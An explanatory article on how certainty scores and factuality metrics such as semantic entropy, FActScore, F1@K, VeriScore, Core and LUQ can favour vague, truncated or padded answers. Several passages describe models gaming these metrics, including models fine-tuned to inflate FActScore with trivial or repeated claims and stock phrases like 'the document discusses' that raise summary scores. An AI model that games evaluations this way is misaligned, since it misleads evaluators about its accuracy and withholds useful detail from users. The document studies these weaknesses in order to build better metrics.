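# The trade-off between specificity and measured certainty in generated text

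## Why vaguer answers can look more certain

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and randomly samples one according to those probabilities, so asking the same question ten times can produce ten different answers. Researchers estimate how sure the model is by collecting several answers to one question and checking their sampling agreement, the degree to which the answers support each other. Measured certainty is any score of how sure the model is, whether it comes from sampling agreement, token probabilities or the model's own stated confidence.

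Scores of this kind are useful because models give false answers in the same fluent tone as true ones, but they can also favour vague answers. "Einstein was born in the 19th century" is a safer answer than "Einstein was born on 14 March 1879", and ten samples will agree on it more readily, but it is little use to someone who wants to know Einstein's birthday. A developer who selects or trains for high measured certainty may get a model with more factual knowledge, or just one that gives vaguer answers.

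Both sentences about Einstein are atomic claims, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information and that a reader can check separately. They differ in specificity, which is how much a claim narrows down the possibilities. Informativeness is how much the whole answer tells the reader, and it depends on the number, specificity and relevance of the answer's claims.

### How sampling gives a measure of certainty

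Counting identical strings does not work well, because a model can word one answer in many ways. "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" are different strings, and a model that wavers between them is not unsure of anything that matters. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, therefore grouped answers by meaning before measuring their spread. They drew a set of answers from the model and passed pairs of them to a smaller model that judges entailment, that is, whether one statement logically implies another. Two answers went into the same cluster only if each entailed the other in the context of the question. The entropy of the clusters is the semantic entropy:

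$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $c$ runs over the clusters, and $P(c \mid x)$ is the total probability of the answers in cluster $c$. The result is 0 when every answer has the same meaning, and it grows as the probability spreads over more meanings.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of France. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. These answers have three different meanings, and their entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over strings is still 0.94. But "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing, so they form one cluster with probability 0.9, and the semantic entropy is $-0.9 \ln 0.9 - 0.1 \ln 0.1$, or 0.33.

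For models whose token probabilities are unavailable, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, replaced $P(c \mid x)$ with the share of sampled answers in each cluster, and found that this discrete version performs about as well. Across 30 combinations of model and task, with ten samples per question, a randomly chosen correct answer had lower semantic entropy than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for an entropy over token sequences. Semantic entropy mainly detects errors that change from sample to sample. If a model has learned a misconception and repeats it every time, the entropy is 0 even though the answer is wrong.

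Two accurate biographies of the same person may cover different facts, so researchers usually split long answers into atomic claims and score each one. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), for example, uses an entailment model to sort 25 resampled answers by whether they entail a claim, contradict it or do neither. The claim's score is the entropy over those three groups. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, used a simpler rule for short answers. They drew 20 further answers and defined the model's confidence in a claim as the fraction of those answers that don't contradict it.

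Mutual entailment and absence of contradiction give different results for vague answers. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked where Barack Obama was born, sometimes answers "Honolulu, Hawaii" and sometimes "Hawaii". "Hawaii" does not entail "Honolulu", so mutual entailment puts the answers in separate clusters and the semantic entropy is high. But the answers don't contradict each other, so confidence is high under the contradiction rule.

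### Broader claims

Coarsening means replacing a claim with a broader one that it implies. A basic fact of probability covers every case of it. If claim $A$ implies claim $B$, then

$$P(A) \le P(B)$$

because every situation in which $A$ is true is one in which $B$ is true as well, and there may be others. Coarsening never lowers the probability of being right.

The same reasoning applies to agreement. Every sampled answer that entails $A$ also entails $B$, so the share of samples that support $B$ is at least as large. It works for the contradiction rule too: an answer that contradicts "Hawaii" also contradicts "Honolulu, Hawaii", so the broader claim can never collect more contradictions. A claim as broad as "Obama was born somewhere" collects none and gets a confidence of 1. (A real entailment model makes mistakes, so measured scores can break the rule now and then. Kuhn and colleagues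 checked theirs against 300 hand-labelled answers and found it right 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another.)

Ten hypothetical answers to the question of when Einstein was born illustrate the size of the effect. Five give 14 March 1879, three give 15 March 1879 and two give 14 April 1879. The table shows how measured certainty changes when the answers keep only the month, the year or the century.

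| Level | Most common claim | Samples in agreement | Semantic entropy | Dates left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 14 March 1879 | 5 of 10 | 1.03 | 1 |
| Month | March 1879 | 8 of 10 | 0.50 | 31 |
| Year | 1879 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 365 |
| Century | 19th century | 10 of 10 | 0 | 36,524 |

The most common date at the day level is correct, but it has the worst score in the table. Moving from the year to the century makes the answer 100 times less specific and leaves both scores unchanged. Someone choosing a level by these scores alone would have good reason to prefer the year to the day, but no reason to prefer it to the century.

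The entropy falls because coarsening merges clusters, and merging clusters cannot raise the entropy. Merging "Paris" with "It's Paris" removed a difference in wording, as the method intends, but the merger in the Einstein example removes a disagreement about the facts. The formula does not distinguish between the two cases.

However, the entropy is only sure to fall if all the samples become coarser together. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others gave just 1998. The clustering step put the full date and the year alone into different clusters, and the method wrongly flagged the answer as a likely confabulation (their word for an error that is arbitrary as well as false). So a model that is vague half of the time can look less certain than one that always gives the full date. The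 gain in measured certainty from vagueness depends on which agreement score a developer uses, and on whether the score applies to one claim or to the whole set of samples.

### Fewer claims

Deleting a low-agreement claim from an answer with many claims can also raise its score, even if the wording of the other claims stays the same. Suppose a short biography of Einstein contains four claims, with these levels of agreement among the samples: he was a physicist (1.0), he won the Nobel Prize for 1921 (0.9), he was born in Ulm (0.8), and he was born on 14 March 1879 (0.5). Deleting the birth date raises the mean agreement from 0.80 to 0.90.

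In general, if $n$ claims have a mean agreement of $m$, deleting a claim with agreement $a$ changes the mean by

$$\frac{m - a}{n - 1}$$

Deleting the claim with the lowest agreement score raises the mean, unless all the claims have the same score, in which case the mean doesn't change. Repeating the deletion can raise the mean further. Without the claim about Ulm, the mean is 0.95. Without the claim about the Nobel Prize as well, it is 1.0, but the only claim left in the biography is that Einstein was a physicist. The same arithmetic applies to factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports.

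Making a claim less specific can raise the score more than deleting it. If the birth date becomes "1879", with an agreement of 1.0, the mean over the four claims is 0.925, against 0.90 when the date is left out, and the reader still learns the year. This happens whenever the broader claim has higher agreement than the average of the others. The incentive to delete claims depends on scoring by the mean. Deleting the date lowers the sum of the agreement levels from 3.2 to 2.7, so a developer who used the sum would have an incentive to pad the text with more claims.

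Token probabilities produce a related effect. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer answers tend to look less likely whatever their content. Kuhn and colleagues note that the usual remedy, averaging the log-probability over the tokens, assumes that uncertainty does not depend on length. That is sometimes roughly true, but a longer answer may really be more uncertain because there is more in it to get wrong.

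### Coarsening, omitting, hedging and abstaining

A model that is unsure of Einstein's birthday has several options, which discussions of "vague" or "cautious" models often conflate. It can coarsen the claim by giving only the year, 1879. It can omit the claim and talk about physics. It can hedge by adding a phrase such as "probably" or "I think", which lowers the stated confidence but leaves the claim unchanged, as in "I think he was born on 14 March 1879." Or it can abstain by declining to answer. Omitting one claim from a longer answer is abstention on a small scale. The main difference is that readers can see the gap when the model says "I don't know his birthday", but may not notice it when a biography leaves the birthday out.

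Unlike vagueness, hedging usually does not affect an agreement score. Yona and colleagues extract the bare claim from each sampled answer before they look for contradictions, so "I think he was born in 1961" counts as agreeing with "1961". They measure the hedge separately as decisiveness, the probability that a reader would assign to the claim from the wording alone. They define an honest model as one whose decisiveness matches its confidence. If the hedge is not removed first, it could make the model look less certain. "He was possibly born in 1961" does not strictly imply that he was, so an entailment model that compares whole sentences could put hedged and unhedged answers into different clusters.

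The same authors tested separate instructions for coarser answers and for hedged ones on five models from the GPT and Gemini families. Their measure of how well decisiveness matches confidence gives 0.5 to a model that always answers decisively. With the instruction to give coarser answers, every model scored between 0.51 and 0.54. With the instruction to hedge, Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on one of the two datasets, but most models stayed below 0.60. The measure compares answers at equal levels of confidence, so making an answer more certain by making it broader does not in itself raise the score. The low scores therefore don't show that coarser answers fail to raise certainty. The two instructions also differed in their effect on how often the models declined to answer, which was about 1% of the time with the standard prompt, 3% with the instruction to be coarser and 10% with the instruction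 to hedge.

Refusals need to be scored separately from other answers. Yona and colleagues leave declined questions out of their scores, while Farquhar and colleagues count it as a success if a system refuses the questions with the highest entropy and is more accurate on the rest. A program that treated refusals as ordinary answers could measure them as completely certain, since ten refusals all mean the same thing and would form a single cluster with an entropy of 0.

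### Older versions of the trade-off

Philosophers had worked out the logic of this long before anyone sampled a language model. Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, wanted a measure of how much a sentence conveys, as opposed to how rare a signal is. They identified the content of a sentence with the possible states of the world that it rules out, and the simplest of their measures is

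$$\text{cont}(i) = 1 - m(i)$$

where $m(i)$ is the probability of sentence $i$. Their running example is a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old, which allows 64 possible outcomes. "*a* is a young male and *b* is a young female" is true in 4 of them. If all 64 are equally likely, the probability of the sentence is 0.06 and its content 0.94. Drop the part about *b* and the sentence is true in 16 outcomes, with a probability of 0.25 and a content of 0.75. Weakening a sentence can never increase its content, which is the inequality from the Einstein example turned upside down.

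The probability in this theory is logical probability, which a sentence has before any evidence comes in. It is easy to confuse with a model's certainty. "Einstein was born on 14 March 1879" has a tiny logical probability, yet a model that has learned the date well will repeat it in every sample. A specific answer can therefore have high measured certainty if the model has learned it well. The trade-off appears when the model has learned the answer only partly or not at all.

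Under this theory, a contradiction has the maximum content because it rules out every possible state. Carnap and Bar-Hillel called it "too informative to be true", but many philosophers have found this consequence hard to accept. The philosopher Luciano Floridi replied that information has to be true to count as information at all. He still treated informativeness as a separate notion, and an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) shows why one might want to. A caterer for an event with exactly 200 guests would be better off with the false forecast of 201 than with the true forecast of "between 100 and 200".

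Karl Popper argued from the same inverse relation that scientists who want informative theories cannot also look for the most probable ones, because a theory's probability falls as its content rises. He said they should prefer bold theories, which are easier to test, and keep those that survive testing. Popper later tried to define closeness to the truth by combining truth and content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, David Miller and Pavel Tichý showed independently in 1974 that his definition fails for false theories. If one false theory has more content than another, it has more true consequences but also more false ones, so the definition cannot rank them. A similar problem arises in giving a single score to a long answer that contains a few errors.

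People seem to handle the trade-off intuitively. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) asked participants to rank estimates of uncertain quantities. For the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987, 90% preferred the estimate "140 to 150" to "50 to 300", even though they knew the correct answer was 159, which only the second range contains.

A follow-up, *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997), studied the people who make the estimates. In it, 44 students answered 42 general-knowledge questions and chose how fine a scale to use. Their best guesses would have been right 5% of the time if always given on the finest scale, and 67% of the time on the second-coarsest. The coarsest scale covered the whole range, so marking it would always have been right, but they used it for only 16% of their answers. Another group had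 to give ranges that they were 95% sure of. Those ranges contained the truth in 43% of cases, and the median participant would have had to make them 17 times as wide to reach 95%. If a guess of 200 to 260 million for the population of the United States were widened that much, the range would start below zero. Yaniv and Foster's explanation is that people give estimates to be useful to a listener, and a range that wide isn't useful.

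Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) studied what people do when they know too little to give an answer that is both confident and informative. Respondents could make their answers as coarse as they liked, but they often gave answers more specific than their confidence warranted. When "don't know" was an option, they could use it to avoid choosing between a confident answer and an informative one.

### From a score to an objective

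In these experiments, imagining a listener favours detail. An agreement score doesn't take a listener into account, and it becomes a problem once developers use it to decide which answers a model gives. They can do this in three main ways. In selection among samples, they generate several answers and keep the one with the best score. In preference training, they use the score to label one answer in a pair as better, then adjust the model to make similar answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, they reward the model's answers during training based on the score, and the training algorithm makes high-reward answers more probable.

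Some uses of agreement invite vagueness less than others. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) built a reward that is higher for correct answers when other samples agree with them and for incorrect answers when other samples don't. They proved that this reward on its own gives the model no direct incentive to become correct. If nearly all the samples are wrong, the reward is highest when they disagree with one another, and if nearly all are right, it is highest when they give the same answer. So they added a separate reward for matching a reference answer. This also limits how vague the model's answers can become, at least if the judge rejects "the 19th century" when the reference gives a date.

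The inequality guarantees that a broader claim has at least as much support among the samples as a narrower one, but it does not show that a model will drift towards broader claims when answers are selected or rewarded for certainty. That depends on whether the samples include vaguer answers, how the score combines the claims in a long answer, and what else the developers reward. The cases that follow therefore address two empirical questions. Does selecting or rewarding certainty or factual precision make answers vaguer? Where it does, can a correction for informativeness restore the detail without restoring the errors?

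## Scoring factual precision and informativeness together

To answer either question, researchers need to measure both how much an answer tells the reader and how much of it is true. TruthfulQA, a benchmark published by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans in 2021, already did both. Its 817 questions invite common misconceptions, for example about what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. An answer counted as truthful if it avoided saying anything false, so "I have no comment" was truthful. Because a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by never committing to an answer, Lin and colleagues also scored whether each answer was informative, meaning that it gave relevant information that reduced the uncertainty raised by the question. They then counted the answers that were both truthful and informative.

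This is harder to do for long answers. A biography with 40 claims can be informative about some things and empty about others, and some of the claims will usually be false. Later metrics therefore count claims, and they differ in which claims they count. Three hypothetical biographies of Einstein show the differences:

- Answer A has 20 claims, and the evidence supports 14 of them.
- Answer B has 5 broad claims, such as "Einstein was born in the 19th century", and the evidence supports all 5.
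- Answer C has 20 trivially true claims, such as "Einstein existed" and "Einstein had a name".

Most people who ask for a biography would want A, although someone who can't tolerate an error might choose B, and probably no one would want C.

### FActScore and its penalty for short answers

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, score an answer by its factual precision:

$$P = \frac{S}{n}$$

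Here $n$ is the number of atomic claims in the answer and $S$ is the number supported by a chosen source (Wikipedia, in the original experiments). A model's FActScore is the average of $P$ over the prompts it doesn't decline. FActScore gives every claim the same weight, and so does *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the metric.

A program splits the answer into sentences, and InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, breaks each sentence into independent claims. For each claim, the program retrieves passages from Wikipedia, and another model labels the claim true or false based on them. With the best checking method for each system, the automatic score came within two percentage points of the score from human annotators.

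Precision ranks both B and C (1.0) above A (0.70). Min and colleagues acknowledge that the metric does not penalize a model for declining too often or giving fewer facts. In their human evaluation, ChatGPT scored 58% and InstructGPT 42%, but ChatGPT declined 14% of the prompts and InstructGPT almost none, which presumably helped ChatGPT's score. Claims late in a biography were also wrong more often than early ones, so a model could probably raise its score by stopping sooner. Models with similar scores can also differ greatly in how much they say. In the results that Min (2023) released with the code, Alpaca 7B scored 39.7% and Vicuna 7B 38.9%, but Alpaca's biographies averaged 17 claims and Vicuna's 46.

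The paper's recommendation is to report the number of claims and the rate of abstention next to the score. The code goes further and multiplies the precision of each answer by a penalty:

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n > 10 \\ e^{\,1 - 10/n} & \text{if } n \le 10 \end{cases}$$

*Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that without the penalty, a response could score 100% with a single correct fact. The penalty lowers B's score from 1.0 to $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37, which puts B below A. C keeps its perfect score because it has more than ten claims.

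The penalty assumes that a reader needs about ten claims, which Min's notes equate with two sentences, and that additional claims make no difference. It also depends on the total number of claims, true or false. Adding five false claims to B would lower its precision to 0.5, but it would also bring the total to ten, which would remove the penalty and raise the score from 0.37 to 0.50.

### F1@K

Jerry Wei and colleagues removed that incentive in 2024 with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. SAFE extracts claims with FActScore's prompt but checks them against Google Search. According to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), a model first rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, then filters out irrelevant claims, writes search queries for the others and judges them by the results. The score combines precision with a form of recall that counts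 only supported claims:

$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

An answer with no supported claims gets an F1@K of 0. $K$ is the number of supported claims at which recall reaches its maximum. With $K = 20$, A has a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 14/20, so its F1@K is 0.70. B has a precision of 1.0 but a recall of 5/20, so its F1@K is 0.40. Adding five invented claims to B would now lower its score to 0.33. All 20 of C's claims are supported, so it still gets 1.0.

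As long as an answer has no more than $K$ supported claims, the formula simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{n + K}$$

and it's easier to see from this version what a model would gain by changing its answer. Suppose it considers adding a claim that has a probability $q$ of being supported. The expected score rises if

$$q > \frac{S}{n + K}$$

which is half of the current score. For A the threshold is 0.35 and for B it is 0.20, so F1@K can reward a model for including claims that are probably false. That is a reasonable price if the reader would rather have a long answer with errors than a short one without, and a bad one otherwise. Past $K$ supported claims, recall stays at 1 and extra claims matter only through precision.

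Coarsening, unlike omission, leaves $n$ the same and can never lower $S$. Making A's six unsupported claims broad enough to be true would raise its score to 1.0. F1@K therefore discourages a model from leaving out Einstein's birthday, but it gives the same credit for the century of his birth as for the day.

The results in *HalluLens* (2025) for LongFact, the set of prompts that accompanies SAFE, show the length correction at work. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models listed, at 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5, against 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo. If Haiku's answers were all alike, those two figures would imply about 39 supported claims in each. Whether 39 claims is too few depends on who is asking, and a single $K$ for a whole set of prompts can't take that into account. (GPT-4 Turbo's own score drops to 66.4 if $K$ is 178.)

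### VeriScore

In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) kept the F1@K formula but changed its inputs. They found that SAFE extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number", and that it split one sentence about a museum into "Longwood House is a place", "Longwood House is a Napoleonic Museum" and two more overlapping claims. Each such claim adds to $n$ and usually to $S$.

VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it, and skips advice, opinions and fiction. The extracting model reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after it, so it can replace pronouns with names without a separate rewriting step. Three annotators compared VeriScore's claim lists with SAFE's and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. To check a claim, VeriScore searches Google for the claim itself and gives a model up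 to ten results.

Some vague claims score badly under this procedure. Song and colleagues count both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, and a claim can be inconclusive because it is too general to check. Their example is a claim that "a systematic review" on nicotine appeared in a certain journal in 2019, which does not identify the review. In a sample of 320 claims, annotators found 55% supported, 3% contradicted and the rest inconclusive. But some broad claims are easy to check. "Einstein was born in the 19th century" describes a verifiable state, and any search will confirm it. B would still score 0.40, and C would still score 1.0 unless the extractor rejected some of its claims.

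Song and colleagues set $K$ for each type of task to the median number of claims that the tested models produce. This assumes that readers want about as much detail as a typical model gives. If all the tested models became terser, $K$ would fall too. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) also uses VeriScore as its main metric, run with GPT-5, but sets $K$ to the median number of supported claims, which is a lower target.

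### Core

*CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) aims to fix the problem shown by Answer C. In the paper's example, a biography of Joe Biden gets perfect precision by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. Core filters the claims after they are extracted, and FActScore, SAFE or a similar metric then checks only the subset that Core selects.

The selection is an optimization problem. Each claim $i$ has a weight $w_i$ and a variable $x_i$, which is 1 if the claim stays and 0 if it goes. A solver looks for the selection with the greatest total weight,

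$$\max \sum_i w_i x_i$$

under two constraints. The first removes repetition: if one claim entails another, then $x_i + x_j \le 1$, so at most one of the two can stay. Paraphrases entail each other, so twenty ways of saying that someone is a footballer count once. The second guards against faulty extraction by requiring that a minimum share of the selected claims really follow from the sentences they came from.

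The weights measure informativeness. Jiang and colleagues wrote a list of "bleached" claims that are true of almost anyone with a biography, including "{topic} is a person", "{topic} breathes" and "{topic} is famous". The weight of a claim $c$ is how surprising it would be to someone who knew only these:

$$w(c) = \min_{h \in H} \bigl(-\log P(c \mid h)\bigr)$$

$H$ is the list, and the probabilities come from a model trained to estimate degrees of entailment. A claim that follows from a bleached claim gets a slightly negative weight, so the solver excludes it because it would lower the total.

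Suppose an answer contains both "Einstein was born on 15 March 1879" and "Einstein was born in 1879". If a reader knew only that he was born in the 19th century and every date was equally likely, the first claim would have a weight of about 10.5 and the second 4.6. The first entails the second, so the solver can keep only one, and it keeps the exact date because that has the higher weight. The date is a day off, so the answer scores 0, whereas plain precision would give it 0.5 for getting the year right. Similarly, a model can't score 0.5 by claiming both that a coin landed heads and that it landed tails if the extractor also lists the combined claim. Core selects the combined claim, which is false, because it is the most surprising of the three.

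To test the filter, Jiang and colleagues trained two models to exploit FActScore. They wrote sample biographies of five people in two styles, one full of obvious claims ("Adil Rami has life. Adil Rami can move.") and the other full of paraphrases of one easy fact. They had Mistral 7B, a small open model, write similar biographies of hundreds of other people, then fine-tuned Mistral and the much weaker GPT-2 on the results. The table gives the factual precision of the biographies, in per cent.

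| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core | SAFE | SAFE with Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 | 61.7 | 61.3 |
| Mistral, obvious claims | 83.0 | 36.2 | 84.8 | 29.6 |
| Mistral, repeated claims | 78.0 | 21.9 | 80.6 | 14.5 |
| GPT-2, obvious claims | 82.2 | 0.7 | 70.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-2, repeated claims | 35.4 | 5.4 | 36.0 | 4.4 |

GPT-2 contains very little information about people, but its biographies with obvious claims scored 28 points higher on FActScore than Mistral's ordinary biographies. SAFE's relevance check did not prevent this. With Core, the ordinary biographies scored higher in every case, and their scores fell by at most 4.4 points. Core reduced the scores of ordinary answers to medical questions more, from 83.4% to 71.3%, while the scores of obvious answers fell from 83.6% to 4.2%.

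Jiang and colleagues also took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and appended obvious or repeated sentences. With fewer than ten added sentences, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but they never did with Core.

These tests cover extreme cases, and Core does less for an answer like B. The weights decide which claims stay, but they play no part in the score, which is still the plain share of supported claims. "Einstein was born in the 19th century" doesn't follow from "Einstein is a person", so it survives the filter and counts for as much as an exact date would. Core's own precision score therefore puts B back above A. Combining the filter with F1@K, which Jiang and colleagues did not test, would give the order that most readers want:

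| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FActScore with penalty | 0.70 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| F1@20 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Precision after Core | 0.70 | 1.00 | undefined |
| F1@20 after Core | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 |

(The last two rows assume that the claims in A and B are all distinct and that none of them follows from a bleached claim. Core removes every claim in C, which leaves a precision of 0/0, and the method has no rule for that case.)

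Even the last row has the same weakness as F1@K, since a longer version of B with 20 different broad claims would score 1.0. Core also assumes that readers want to learn whatever they couldn't have guessed, so Einstein's shoe size would have a high weight. Jiang and colleagues allow for this by setting the weight to 0 if a model classifies the sentence as irrelevant.

### Raising a score with empty phrases

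Some metrics for summaries use a trained model to score how consistent a summary is with its source document, instead of counting claims. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) shows that text containing no information can raise these scores.

The phrase "the document discusses" was chosen after a search for word pairs that were unusually common in the highest-scoring fifth of summaries. On four of the six metrics tested (SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck), replacing the whole summary with a fixed phrase like this one raised the average score by more than 0.2. Appending the phrase to a summary raised it by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the summary's factual errors. In one hand-picked example, the MiniCheck score of a false claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49.

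The scoring models seem to have learned to associate certain wording with accurate summaries. The effect doesn't come from broader claims being more likely to be true, because an incomplete sentence is neither true nor false. A developer who trained a model to raise such a score could get stock phrases instead of vague facts, and neither F1@K nor Core would apply, since there would be no claims to count.

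The metric that barely moved was GPT-4o mini, prompted to rate consistency. Another fault was that it sometimes relied on what it learned in training instead of the source document. When the document contradicted well-known facts, the metric in 3% of cases rated a true but unsupported summary above one that matched the document. It made the reverse error in 0.2% of cases when the document was accurate.

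### Weighting claims by what the reader needs

F1@K and Core share a flaw in that they let any claim count toward the target number of facts. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, argue that the right number can't be inferred from what models produce, because it depends on the question, the level of detail requested and what the reader needs to know. Several metrics from 2025 and 2026 replace the target number with a list of facts that a good answer should contain. A vague answer can therefore score lower. For example, "Einstein was born in 1879" counts as one supported claim under F1@K, but a strict judge would give it no credit for the reference fact "Einstein was born on 14 March 1879".

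In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) first measured how much older metrics miss. They collected answers to 6,733 questions and had a model write two altered versions of each answer, one with the most important piece of information removed and one with it falsified. For a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the original answer says Apache, one altered version says Sioux, and the other leaves the tribe out. FActScore was about the same for the complete answers and those missing the key fact, and only 5 to 7% lower for those with the key fact wrong. Removing the key information cut the average number of claims from 22 to 17 for questions with a single answer and from 29 to 20 for open-ended ones, yet precision hardly changed.

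Their alternative, VITAL, uses GPT-4o to label each claim in the answer as vital, okay or less important for the question. Precision then covers only the vital claims. Recall is the share of vital facts from the source documents that the answer includes, and a separate flag shows whether any vital fact is missing. Answering "several" when asked how many planets there are would fail on recall. VITAL suits readers who want the question answered and regard the rest as background, so it fits a question about planets better than "Tell me about George Washington". Even for questions with a single answer, GPT-4o labelled three facts as vital on average.

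Jafari and colleagues use a sliding scale. They retrieve documents on the question, have a model extract the facts and rate each one from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and again for salience, or how central it is to the topic. They rescale the ratings to between 0 and 1 and combine them in a weighted sum, the importance of the fact. Recall is then

$$R_w = \frac{\text{total importance of the facts that the answer covers}}{\text{total importance of all the reference facts}}$$

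Importance-weighted recall gives 0.67 to an answer that covers one fact of importance 1 and misses two of importance 0.25, whereas unweighted recall would give it 0.33. The scheme assumes that readers want the facts in the retrieved documents, in proportion to a model's ratings of their importance.

On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims for every reference fact and GPT-4o mini made 5.2. Although Gemini made more claims, its unweighted recall was only slightly higher (44% against 43%), and its precision was lower (29% against 39%). F1@K would have counted every supported claim towards recall, whether or not it matched a reference fact.

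A metric from Meta puts an explicit price on imprecision. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, introduce GAMUT, a set of 1,813 questions that a person wearing smart glasses might ask about something in view, such as what a dish is and how to make it. Each question has a checklist that a model drafted and human annotators revised. A judge marks each item as met, partially met, missing or contradicted. "Partially met" is for answers that are right but imprecise, such as the correct genus of a plant without the species. If $m$, $p$, $o$ and $c$ are the numbers of items with each verdict, the score is

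$$s = \frac{m + 0.5\,p - 2c}{m + p + o + 2c}$$

The checklist has three tiers, and the final score weights content that a correct answer must contain at 0.6, valuable additions at 0.3 and context at 0.1.

In a tier with a single item, the species of a plant, the right species scores 1, the genus 0.5, no answer 0 and a wrong species −1. A model that is right about the species with probability $q$ has an expected score of $2q - 1$ if it names the species, so it should do so only if $q$ is above 0.75, and otherwise give the genus. In a tier with many items, the threshold is somewhat higher because the penalty for a contradiction is larger relative to the scores for the other verdicts. F1@K has no such threshold, since under it giving the genus is always at least as good as naming the species.

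The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%. The same model drafted the questions and checklists, which may have helped it, although annotators checked the drafts over several rounds. Chen and colleagues don't always require specific content. If a question asks for dishes that use an ingredient, for example, naming any two might be enough for the main credit, and naming more earns credit in the tier below. But the annotators still decide how much detail counts as complete, and they assumed a reader who wants several paragraphs. GAMUT therefore gives a lower score to an answer that only names the dish, even if that is all the reader wanted.

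*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) includes a case where the choice of metric determines whether training appears to help. After training with a method called FAITH, a model wrote biographies with an average of 0.6 claims each. In one of the paper's two sets of measurements, its precision was 0.37, the highest of any method in that set and well above the untrained model's 0.28, but its F1@20 was only 0.04, compared with 0.33 for the untrained model.

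## Choosing the response with the lowest uncertainty

Selection is the simplest way to act on a certainty score, since it needs no training. A developer collects several answers to a question and returns the one with the lowest uncertainty. *Luq* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with biographies of roughly 200 to 300 words, and the answers usually became more precise. It is harder to tell whether they also became less informative, because the paper gives no claim count for the selected answers.

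### How LUQ works

LUQ, short for Long-text Uncertainty Quantification, starts with one answer and $n$ further samples from the same model. A program splits each response into sentences, and an entailment model compares every sentence with each of the other responses. It produces three numbers, for entailment, contradiction and neither. LUQ ignores the third and converts the first two, $\ell_e$ and $\ell_c$, into the support that response $r'$ gives to sentence $s$:

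$$P(s, r') = \frac{e^{\ell_e}}{e^{\ell_e} + e^{\ell_c}}$$

The confidence $C(r_i)$ of a response is its average support, taken over all its sentences and all the other responses. The model's uncertainty about question $x$ is then

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{n+1} \sum_{i} \bigl(1 - C(r_i)\bigr)$$

LUQ-Ensemble calculates $U(x)$ for several models and returns the answer of the model with the lowest value.

These formulas don't measure how informative a sentence is. In the hypothetical example of Einstein's birthday, five of the ten samples gave 14 March 1879, three gave 15 March and two gave 14 April. If each answer is one sentence and the entailment model makes no mistakes, $U$ is 0.69 for the full dates, 0.36 if the samples give only the month and year, and 0 if they give only the year. If a second model always answered "the 19th century", LUQ-Ensemble would return that answer instead of a date.

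LUQ ignores the probability of "neither", which matters when samples differ in detail. Suppose a sentence gives Einstein's full date of birth and another response gives only the year. The year neither implies nor contradicts the date, so the entailment model might assign 90% to "neither", 8% to entailment and 2% to contradiction. LUQ's support would be 0.8, compared with 0.08 for the plain entailment probability. With 2% for entailment and 8% for contradiction, LUQ's support would be 0.2. The score for a detail that other samples leave out therefore depends on a rather arbitrary ratio between two small probabilities.

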